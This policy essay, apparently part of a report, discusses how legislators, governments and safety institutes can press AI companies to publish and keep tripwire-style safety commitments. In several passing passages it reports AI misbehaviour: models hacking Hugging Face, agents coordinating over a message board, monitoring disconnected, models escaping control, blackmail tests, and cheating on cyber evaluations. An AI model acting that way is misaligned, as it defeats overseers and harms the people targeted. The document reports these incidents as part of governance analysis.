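On the day of the House letters, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development. Sanders (2026) quoted a pledge from each. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause when it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Meta had said in 2025 that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI had said, also in 2025, that it would "halt further development" at its own critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders told the companies to "stand by your words" and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't.

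Stanciuc observes in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) that Sanders was not asking the companies to accept a new principle. That made his demand harder to dismiss as outside interference. But Sanders did not show that the conditions in the pledges had been met. He wrote that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", citing the CIA director's comparison of AI models to nuclear weapons. Each pledge depends on the company's own threshold, and Meta's applies only if the company also can't mitigate the risk. In February, Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause, so it could truthfully answer that the 2023 wording no longer applied.

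Sanders also asked no questions. He could have asked each company whether the sentence he quoted was still in force, whether any model had met its conditions, and what the company had stopped as a result. OpenAI would have had the most to explain, but Sanders did not mention its 7 August announcement. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, OpenAI had said that Astra might be the first model to reach its critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing internal uses of the model that didn't meet new security standards.

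More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help build an international way to pace development. Stanciuc notes that they argued no company could risk slowing down alone. A senator writing to three competitors could ask each, "Would you pause if the other two agreed to?" If all three said yes, the government would have a basis for negotiation, and a refusal would show which company was the obstacle.

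### Turning a vague question into four useful ones

If a legislator asks an AI company, "Is your model safe?", the company will say yes or that safety is its highest priority, and nobody can check either answer. The table replaces that question with four questions based on the disclosure checklist. The company and its answers are invented.

| Question | Evasive answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
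| Has any model you have trained, released or not, reached the weapons-advice threshold in your current framework? Who decided, and when? | "None of our products poses an unacceptable risk." | "Yes. We have treated an unreleased model, Model B, as past the threshold since 12 May. Our head of safety made the decision." |
| What test result counts as reaching the threshold, and how did your most capable model do? | "We consider results from a wide range of leading evaluations." | "The threshold is met if two or more of 40 novices complete a harmless task as hard as making the weapon. With Model B, three did." |
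| Which protections does the framework then require, and when was each one ready? | "We take a layered approach to safety and are always improving it." | "It requires a filter against weapons advice and stronger security for the model's weights. The filter passed outside testing on 3 June. The security work is unfinished." |
| What are you delaying until the protections are ready, and who can waive the delay? | "We would never release a model we believed to be unsafe." | "We are delaying Model B's release. Only the board can waive this, and it would have to publish its reasons within a week." |

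The first evasive answer may be true, but "products" leaves out unreleased models, and "unacceptable" replaces the company's written threshold with a standard it hasn't defined. The last evasive answer depends entirely on what the company believes and doesn't name anything the company is delaying, though it sounds like the firmest promise in the table.

The adequate answers are less reassuring, and they give the legislator more to ask about. In Karnofsky's example, a company that can't protect a model's weights should not even store the model, so the legislator could ask why this company is keeping Model B. If a model would really enable 10 percent of novices to succeed, there is about an 8 percent chance that fewer than two out of 40 would do so and the company's test would miss the model, so the legislator could also ask whether the company plans a larger trial.

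The first and last questions work best aloud at a hearing, because a witness can answer them in a sentence or two. The other two need figures and dates, so it makes sense to send them in advance or ask for written answers. If the witness says "I don't know", the member can ask who does and request that person's answer by a fixed date. A company that considers an answer confidential should claim confidentiality for that question alone and give the answer privately to the committee or a safety institute.

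### Whether public questions change what companies do

The events of summer 2026 are a useful test, because legislators applied a lot of pressure and the dates are clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own test records |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces limits on internal use of Astra |
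| 10 August | House Democrats and Sanders send their letters |
| 24 August | Anthropic replies to the House letter |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to the House letter |

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and more than two weeks before the letters. OpenAI restricted Astra three days before the letters. The letters therefore can't have caused the two clearest changes in conduct, although both companies may have expected Congress to ask questions soon.

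OpenAI published its technical report after the letters. The reports on the incident contained important new facts, though neither company released its logs. Casar's follow-up mentions that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice before the company stopped the tests. OpenAI had already begun a review in July, so it might have published its report without the letters, though they may have affected its timing or detail.

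After Sen. Bernie Sanders sent his letter, his office argued for his bill to ban superintelligent AI by saying that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. This is an overstatement for OpenAI, which had restricted Astra and held back a training run. But OpenAI restricted Astra before Sanders wrote, and there is no sign that his letter led the company to hold back the training run.

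Public questions seem to have been better at getting information on the record than at changing conduct. Both companies replied, although the members who wrote to them were in the minority party and had no power to compel an answer. People with more power than Casar can also use his list of unanswered questions. California's Attorney General, for instance, could use it to decide which records to request. The Next Web contrasts the letters with the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It also notes that the AI Office publishes nothing. The public has learned more from Casar's letters, though European officials may well know more than he does.

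Much of the material in the letters came from journalists, outside researchers and company employees. The House members relied on Reuters for reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Blumenthal cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents on an abandoned German website, and a *Time* article that quoted an OpenAI employee. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios in November, and that some employees feared future models could not be released safely. Four senators responded by calling for immediate action. Legislators who want to ask better questions therefore have a strong reason to protect whistleblowers.

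A company also has more reason to answer if it expects a subpoena or a new law. In August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) predicted that Congress would produce little except public pressure and bills meant to send a message, but that subpoenas would follow if Democrats won either chamber. Members of the minority can prepare by keeping a list of the questions a company has ignored, which a future committee chair can turn into a subpoena within days.

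Legislators can easily measure the effect of their letters. Before sending one, staff can list what the company has already published on each question, so that they don't mistake a summary of old blog posts for new disclosure. When the reply arrives, they can count only what is new. Several months later, they can check whether the company did anything it had not already announced.

### Whether quoting pledges discourages clear ones

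Sanders could quote three companies because they had made clear promises. The prospect of being quoted, like the prospect of a lawsuit, gives a company a reason to be vague. Companies have a similar reason not to disclose. Anthropic published its tests on blackmail and its report on the espionage campaign, and members of Congress questioned it about both. A company that had run no such tests, or had kept them secret, would have avoided those questions.

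There is little evidence that this has happened. Sanders's letter can't have caused Anthropic to loosen its promise to pause, because the company did so six months before he quoted the old version. It may have foreseen, though, that someone would hold it to those words. Sanders had another reason to choose these three companies, since all had recently reported models escaping their control. He didn't write to Google, which had also published a framework.

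The effect probably depends on whether the questioner checks the facts first. Imagine a company that promised to stop at a certain threshold, reached it and stopped. If a senator asks what it did, the clear promise helps the company show that it kept its word. If the senator accuses it of betrayal without checking, the company gets the same bad publicity as one that broke its promise, and has less reason to make another. Sanders's letter came close to this in OpenAI's case. He accused the company of betraying its commitment three days after it had restricted a model under the same framework, and did not ask whether those restrictions were enough.

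A committee could also reduce the problem by sending the four questions above to every major developer, including those with vague frameworks or none, and publishing the answers in one table. A company that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would then have to give a threshold and a test result or leave those cells empty, next to competitors that had filled them in.

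## Using private meetings and negotiated pledges

Public questions work best for finding out what a company has already done. Getting a company to make a new commitment usually requires private talks first, because few executives will come up with one on camera and their lawyers will want to review the wording.

Governments usually bring several competing companies together and circulate a draft text, which shifts the discussion from whether to make a pledge to how to word it. They also set a public deadline, often the date of a summit, for each company to publish its own document. A ministry can do this in a few months without new legislation.

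### The White House commitments of July 2023

In May 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 21 July the White House had secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies agreed to test their models with red teams, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, report on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to major problems such as climate change. None of the eight commitments includes a tripwire or specifies what a company will delay if a test goes badly.

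Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no items that kept the commitments' original wording. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

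The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. That figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that make them averaged 84 percent, which was still better than for any other commitment.

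The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three items and none met all three, so the average can't be above 21 percent.

A company can score low without having broken its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. High scores also don't prove that the pledge worked. Every company met the item on reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to advertise their models.

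The scoring was hard because the White House commitments rarely define what counts as keeping them. For example, companies committed to "protecting children", and Meta earned that point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

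### The request before Bletchley

In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November. The companies did not have to sign a common text, but they answered under the same nine headings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published answers by the summit, and the government released its own guide to good practice alongside them.

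The first heading, "responsible capability scaling", was close to a request for if-then commitments. In its guide, the government suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, decide which mitigations each one requires, and be prepared to pause. Anthropic could describe the policy it had published that September. OpenAI wrote that it was developing one, and published its Preparedness Framework in December.

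Anthropic had clearly been working on its policy before the request, and OpenAI may have been too. Companies had about a month to answer, so they could do little more than describe what they already did or planned. But the common headings made the answers easy to compare, and outside researchers soon scored them against the government's recommendations.

### How Britain and South Korea got the Seoul pledge

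The Seoul commitments of May 2024 combined the two methods. Companies signed a common text, as they had for the White House, and each promised to publish its own document, as they had for Bletchley. This time they were asked to include thresholds, and they had almost nine months, until the Paris summit, to write something new.

Letting each company set its own thresholds probably helped Britain and South Korea get signatures, but it is also why the resulting frameworks are so uneven. Outsiders can read the pledge's final text but not the drafts, so they can't tell which passages the companies weakened.

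Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, counting xAI's draft. xAI said it would finish the draft within three months but took until August.

Anyone could check this promise in an afternoon by looking for sixteen documents, whereas Wang and colleagues had to make 480 separate judgements to assess the White House commitments. The hosts of a future summit could take advantage of this by publishing, on the day the deadline passes, a list of who met it.

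### Why companies promise together and then drift

Suppose three competing companies each need three more months to finish the protections for a new model. A company that delays alone loses $40 million in sales to the other two. If all three delay, each loses only $5 million, because customers have nowhere else to go. Each values the delay at $15 million, because it lowers the risk of a disaster and improves the company's reputation. A company that releases while the others wait takes $30 million in sales from them. The table uses these invented figures to show the result for one company.

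| | The other two release | The other two delay |
|---|---|---|
| It delays | Loses $25 million | Gains $10 million |
| It releases | No change | Gains $30 million |

All three companies would rather delay together than release together, but none would delay alone. A meeting can help them agree to a joint delay. Officials can make signing even safer by having the pledge take effect only once named competitors have signed.

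The right-hand column shows why the pledge may not last. Once the other two companies are waiting, the third earns $20 million more by breaking it. The third company would have less reason to do so if the others could see the breach at once and release their own models, since it would then lose most of that gain. A joint pledge therefore needs each company to publish its test results and the dates on which its protections were ready.

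Officials should get advice on competition law before they hold such a meeting, because rivals who agree among themselves to delay products may be breaking the law. The legal risk is lower if each company makes its promise to the government and nobody discusses prices, customers or launch plans at the meeting.

Pledges also fade because nobody is responsible for them. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments it obtained from AI companies. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. The companies' promises formally survived, but the administration that had obtained them was gone. The companies had promised to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, so the pledges had no fixed end date.

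The wording also dated quickly. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The two groups of companies had therefore made different promises.

An organisation that keeps meeting may slow the decline. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent in the study, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. But the members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write and publish documents, so the forum may account for little of the difference.

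### The American order of June 2026

The US government now negotiates pre-release access to models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but held off because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar order on 2 June.

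The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It works as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities and sets a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies.
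3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

This is only half of an if-then commitment, because the government has set a threshold but reaching it doesn't oblige the developer to add protections or delay anything. The order also expressly creates no licensing requirement. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could coach someone through making a biological weapon might not qualify.

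Officials finished the framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with companies including those three, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish it.

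The framework would reportedly require the developer to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit its own employees' access. This sounds useful because it would partly cover internal use, which most earlier proposals neglected. But nobody outside the process can confirm that the framework includes these requirements, or see how binding it is.

### The British plan for 2027

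Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
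- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims would support if-then commitments, but none of the four includes a threshold or a delay. The first may be impossible to promise honestly. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A company could still say what it will do if it can't show that it would notice a problem and be able to step in, and British negotiators could ask for that instead.

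They have an early chance, because the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could list what each developer must state for every tripwire. Since the G20's members are governments, Britain would also need a separate pledge for companies to sign, with a date for publishing the results.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This gives up some leverage, since a company has more reason to sign a pledge when the alternative is a bill already before Parliament. The government could keep some of it by publishing a draft bill and saying when the bill will be introduced if the talks fail.

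### What secrecy costs

Officials have good reason to hold some talks in private, since test materials and security details should stay confidential. But the US order classifies only the test and the threshold, so the White House could have published the framework's terms while keeping the test secret.

Without a public text, nobody can check whether a company has kept its pledges. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework's text on 7 August, along with the list of participants, the terms and the legal authority. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first release ran to 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October, three months after the companies agreed to the framework, the government withheld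 all 30 of the records it listed, including a seven-page document with the framework's title, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Companies invited to a private meeting also gain an advantage over those that are not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that uninvited companies still did not know what the framework contained. They can't easily decide whether to opt in to terms they haven't seen, a problem Semafor raised before the meeting. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

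Private talks also increase the risk of capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Three companies commented on the draft that would apply to their own models. Consulting them was sensible because they know the most about those models, but if they persuaded officials to raise the threshold or narrow a definition, no outside expert had the chance to object. Officials can reduce this risk by showing the same draft to independent researchers and smaller developers, and by publishing the changes each company requested.

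### Persuasion and coercion in the United States

American officials must also consider how hard they press companies. The First Amendment limits the government's power to control speech, and in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court applied it to informal pressure. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had told an insurer she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, was unlawful coercion, but said that officials may criticise and try to persuade. Vullo's former department will make rules under New York's RAISE Act.

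Courts look at an official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. A regulator therefore has to be more careful than a legislator with no direct power over the company. Such a case can also be hard to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not link their injuries closely enough to that pressure.

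*Vullo* concerned pressure to punish or suppress speech. It is less settled how far the ruling protects a company that would rather not publish its tripwires, or that wants to release a model. An official who wants to avoid this legal risk can say, "We think you should publish by 1 June, and we will list the companies that have." It would be much riskier to add that the company's pending export licence might depend on its answer.

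The same concern applies to the voluntary review of models. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations early access to its Mythos model, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5. Even if nobody made a threat at the August meeting, the companies had reason to wonder what would happen if they refused. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

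Congress has taken some interest in this kind of pressure. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ordered a study of how the government encourages or pressures AI companies on content moderation and model outputs. The study would also have recommended remedies for people the government had unlawfully censored.

### What to publish after a meeting

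Officials can hold a private conversation and still publish its outcome. In November, two days after Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, his office named both men and summarised what he had asked, including how concerned they were about the pace of progress, but it did not publish their answers.

A fuller note could fit on one page. This example is invented:

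> On 3 March the minister met Companies A, B and C. Company D declined the invitation. The minister asked each company to publish, by 1 June, the test result that would trigger its protections against weapons advice, and what it would delay until those protections were ready. A and B agreed. C agreed to publish the test result but not what it would delay. The ministry moved the deadline from 1 May at A's request. The draft text and each company's comments are attached. The ministry has withheld one paragraph, which describes a security weakness. No law requires the companies to do this, and refusing will not affect any licence, contract or investigation. The ministry offered nothing in return. On 2 June, it will publish a list of the companies that met the deadline. The head of its AI team is responsible for checking the documents and will report again on 1 December.

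The attached comments let readers see how the companies changed the text. The third paragraph protects the companies from pressure and the ministry from accusations of coercion or favouritism. It does this only if it is true, so officials should settle any offer or threat before they write it. Naming a person and a second date gives the next government something to continue.

The ministry should give the companies a fixed time, such as a week, to correct factual errors before it publishes the note. It should send the same request to companies that weren't invited, so that smaller developers can make the same promise and get the same credit.

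## Getting safety institutes to publish tripwires of their own

A safety institute could publish its own tripwires, giving readers a standard set by someone who isn't selling the model. If a government publishes only the companies' commitments, readers can compare the companies only with each other, and if all of them have set their tripwires too high, each will look normal. An institute may also know more about the danger than the companies do, because, as the AI Security Institute points out, state evaluators can draw on national security expertise.

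In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky sketched a timeline in which institutes would spend the next year or two advising on where to set tripwires and which mitigations should accompany them. Those two years ended in September 2026, and neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a recommended tripwire for any risk.

### What an institute can publish

Institutes can publish three kinds of document that help people judge a company's commitments:

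- **A recommended tripwire** states a capability, the test result that would show a model has it, and the protections a developer should then have in place.
- **Evaluation methods and results** show how to measure a capability and how particular models performed.
- **Guidance on frameworks** lists what a company's document should contain but leaves the company to fill in the answers.

Safety institutes have published some guidance and many results, but almost no tripwires. Without a recommended tripwire, readers can't say that a company's own threshold is too high.

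### What Britain has published

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published just before the Bletchley summit, still offers good advice on frameworks. A threshold should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met it. Companies should set lower buffer thresholds to trigger action early. They should tell the government when a model meets a threshold, and again before release, once they have put the mitigations in place and reassessed the risk.

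But the government did not recommend a threshold of its own. As an example, it suggested avoiding a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". Two observers could easily disagree about "significantly", so the example fails the government's own test. The government called the document a potential menu and said it was not suggesting any particular combination of policies.

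A year later, the new institute seemed ready to go further. In *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that it was working with industry, academics and other countries to "flesh out specific thresholds" for the dangers that governments had named at Seoul. In February 2025 the institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds at the Paris summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of that session, ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

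The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) set out the practices the institute considered most urgent. The institute said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. Not wanting to mandate requirements is no reason to withhold a threshold, since companies would be free to ignore one that was only recommended.

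The AI Security Institute's evaluations are much more specific. In its first year, it tested 16 models using automated question sets, expert red teams and trials in which novices attempted potentially harmful tasks with a model's help. In spring 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The institute could easily turn this test into a tripwire. For example, it could recommend that a developer hold back any model that completes the simulation in three of ten attempts until outside testers have failed to get past the model's misuse protections.

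A tripwire of "three of ten attempts" would mean little unless the institute also stated how much computing the agent may use and checked how the model succeeded. In its research on methods, the institute found that raising the computing limit changes an agent's measured ability, and it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The institute has already set conditions like these for itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring and redesign the tests before resuming them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. The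 conditions worked like an if-then commitment, although the institute set them only after the accident.

### What the United States has published

The US institute released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of powerful models, in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The guidance advises developers to define how much misuse risk they would find unacceptable, and to plan to change a model's development or release if the safeguards aren't ready in time. This has the structure of an if-then commitment, but each developer sets its own tripwire.

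CAISI's recent evaluations compare models with each other. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. That comparison helps in judging a race with China, but a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous if the leaders are well past the tripwire. NIST also announced a new evaluation platform that month, which will grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

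The US government has one threshold, a classified one for cyber capabilities in its voluntary review of new models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose even the testing metrics when it finalised the review's framework. Nobody outside the process can therefore compare the threshold with a company's.

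### The Shanghai framework

Among state-backed bodies, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to recommending an if-then commitment. In July 2025 the lab, a nonprofit that also builds its own models, published a risk framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI as an example for other developers to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model approaching a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and more oversight before work on it continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

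One of the red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, to assess the risk. The red line doesn't specify whose barriers or how much lower. Question sets are also better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. Still, the laboratory made a commitment that specifies a capability, a test and a consequence in one public document.

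In November 2025 another Chinese body, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, assessed fifteen models that write code and rated two of them high risk. The British institute, by contrast, says it never endorses a model's safety.

| Publication | Capability | Result that counts | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government guide, 2023 | Loose examples | None | Set its own mitigations and prepare to pause |
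| British cyber evaluations | Specific attacks in simulation | Scores, with no recommended cut-off | Not stated |
| NIST AI 800-1 drafts | Areas of misuse | Developer decides | Change its plans if safeguards aren't ready |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Cyber capability | Comparison with American models | Not stated |
| Shanghai framework | Named red lines | Named question sets | Add protections, then restrict development or release |

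### Levers over an institute

Committee questions are the quickest way to press a safety institute to publish tripwires. On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order suits questions about tripwires because a member can get a company to state its threshold and, an hour later, ask the institute whether it would have chosen a lower one.

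Committees can also write to the responsible minister. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*). She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his response. He could answer that question with a yes and some reassurance. He would find it harder to evade a question such as "By what date will the institute publish the test result at which it would advise a company to hold a model back?"

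The AI Security Institute sits inside a government department, so a minister can direct it to publish tripwires. Its advice can also become public quickly. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the next day he quoted the letter to MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The letter warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development. Burnham could reply by asking the institute how much automation should trigger which protections, and publish its answer too.

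A legislature can use the budget to get an institute to publish tripwires, but it should reserve money for the work rather than threaten cuts, because an institute that loses staff will be even slower to publish. Suppose Congress gives CAISI $100 million a year, and a trial of whether a model can guide amateurs through a safe but difficult laboratory task costs $20,000 per participant. A trial with 300 participants would cost $6 million, or 6 percent of the budget. The cost per participant is invented, but CAISI could afford the trial even at twice that cost. Without reserved money, CAISI might reasonably spend its whole budget evaluating whichever models came out that year.

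A duty to respond would make the institute use its tripwires. Whenever a large developer changed a tripwire or mitigation, the institute would have perhaps 60 days to publish a short opinion on whether the new version was stricter or looser than its own recommendation. The duty should exclude minor edits to limit the workload. Twelve companies have published frameworks, so three revisions a year from each would require 36 opinions.

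The strongest lever is a law that gives the institute a specific task and a deadline.

### What the Great American AI Act would have asked of CAISI

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June 2026 draft of this bill would have established CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and given it the job of evaluating American and foreign AI systems. The director would also have received companies' incident reports and licensed their auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the director could have ordered extra audits after an incident, and that the draft included a voluntary testing programme for models. By January 2028, and every year after, the director would have had to recommend whether to update the law's key definitions.

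None of these tasks requires CAISI to say where a tripwire should be. The yearly advice on defining "frontier model" comes closest, but that definition determines which companies the law covers, not what they should do when a model becomes dangerous.

The omission would have caused trouble for the auditors. They had to judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks", and without a public reference point each would have needed its own idea of what was acceptable. Congress could have provided one by adding a clause like this:

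> Within one year of enactment, and every year after that, the Director shall publish a recommended threshold for each of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. For each threshold, the Director shall state the test result that would meet it, the protections a developer should then have in place, and the activities the developer should delay until those protections are in place. If the Director cannot recommend a threshold, the Director shall publish the reasons and the evidence needed to recommend one.

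The clause would not create a prescriptive mandate, because companies could still ignore the recommendations. The last sentence lets a director say that the science isn't ready, but doesn't let the director stay silent. The draft's disclosure and audit sections would have expired after three years, so without the one-year deadline, an institute might have finished just as they lapsed.

The clause would also fit the FRONTIER Act if it named that bill's new Under Secretary of Commerce or required the Under Secretary to consult CAISI.

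### Dependence on companies for access

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill may hesitate to recommend a threshold they dislike. The British institute cannot compel a company to share a model. It tests unreleased models under voluntary partnerships with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart, and later that year the two examined versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

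Governments can interrupt access too. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

However, an institute doesn't need an unreleased model to write a tripwire. It needs to know which capability would be dangerous, and that is mainly a question for experts on weapons and cyberattacks. It can try out its tests on open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. In July the institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap also makes a public tripwire more useful. If a closed model crosses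 it in January and the gap stays the same, the government can expect a freely downloadable model to cross it between May and August.

The institute needs access to a new model to find out whether it has crossed the tripwire. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Parliament could create that power, but most leading developers are American or Chinese, and some might delay or withhold a model's release in Britain rather than hand it over. As an easier step, the institute could publish, for each major release, whether it had access beforehand and for how long.

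Dependence can also come from people's careers. In her letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest for the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, to keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. An institute that recommends tripwires should publish the financial interests of everyone who worked on them, including any job offers from developers.

### Secrecy

Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not publish all of its results because they often contain sensitive material. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute has also withheld its detailed methods to prevent manipulation of the tests. Both are sound reasons to withhold test questions and transcripts, but, as with companies, they don't justify withholding the wording of a tripwire or the date a model met it.

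If an institute publishes a tripwire but keeps the test secret, readers have to trust the institute. It can earn some of that trust by letting legislators with security clearance, or a partner institute, inspect the test and confirm that it matches the public description.

### Changes of political direction

A new government can lose interest in an institute's work or give it a different purpose. After the renamings of 2025, the American institute seems to have changed its name again, since by October 2026 its British partner was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Even a friendly government may not carry out its plans. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed a British plan to put their institute on a statutory footing, but two years later it still had no legal power to obtain models.

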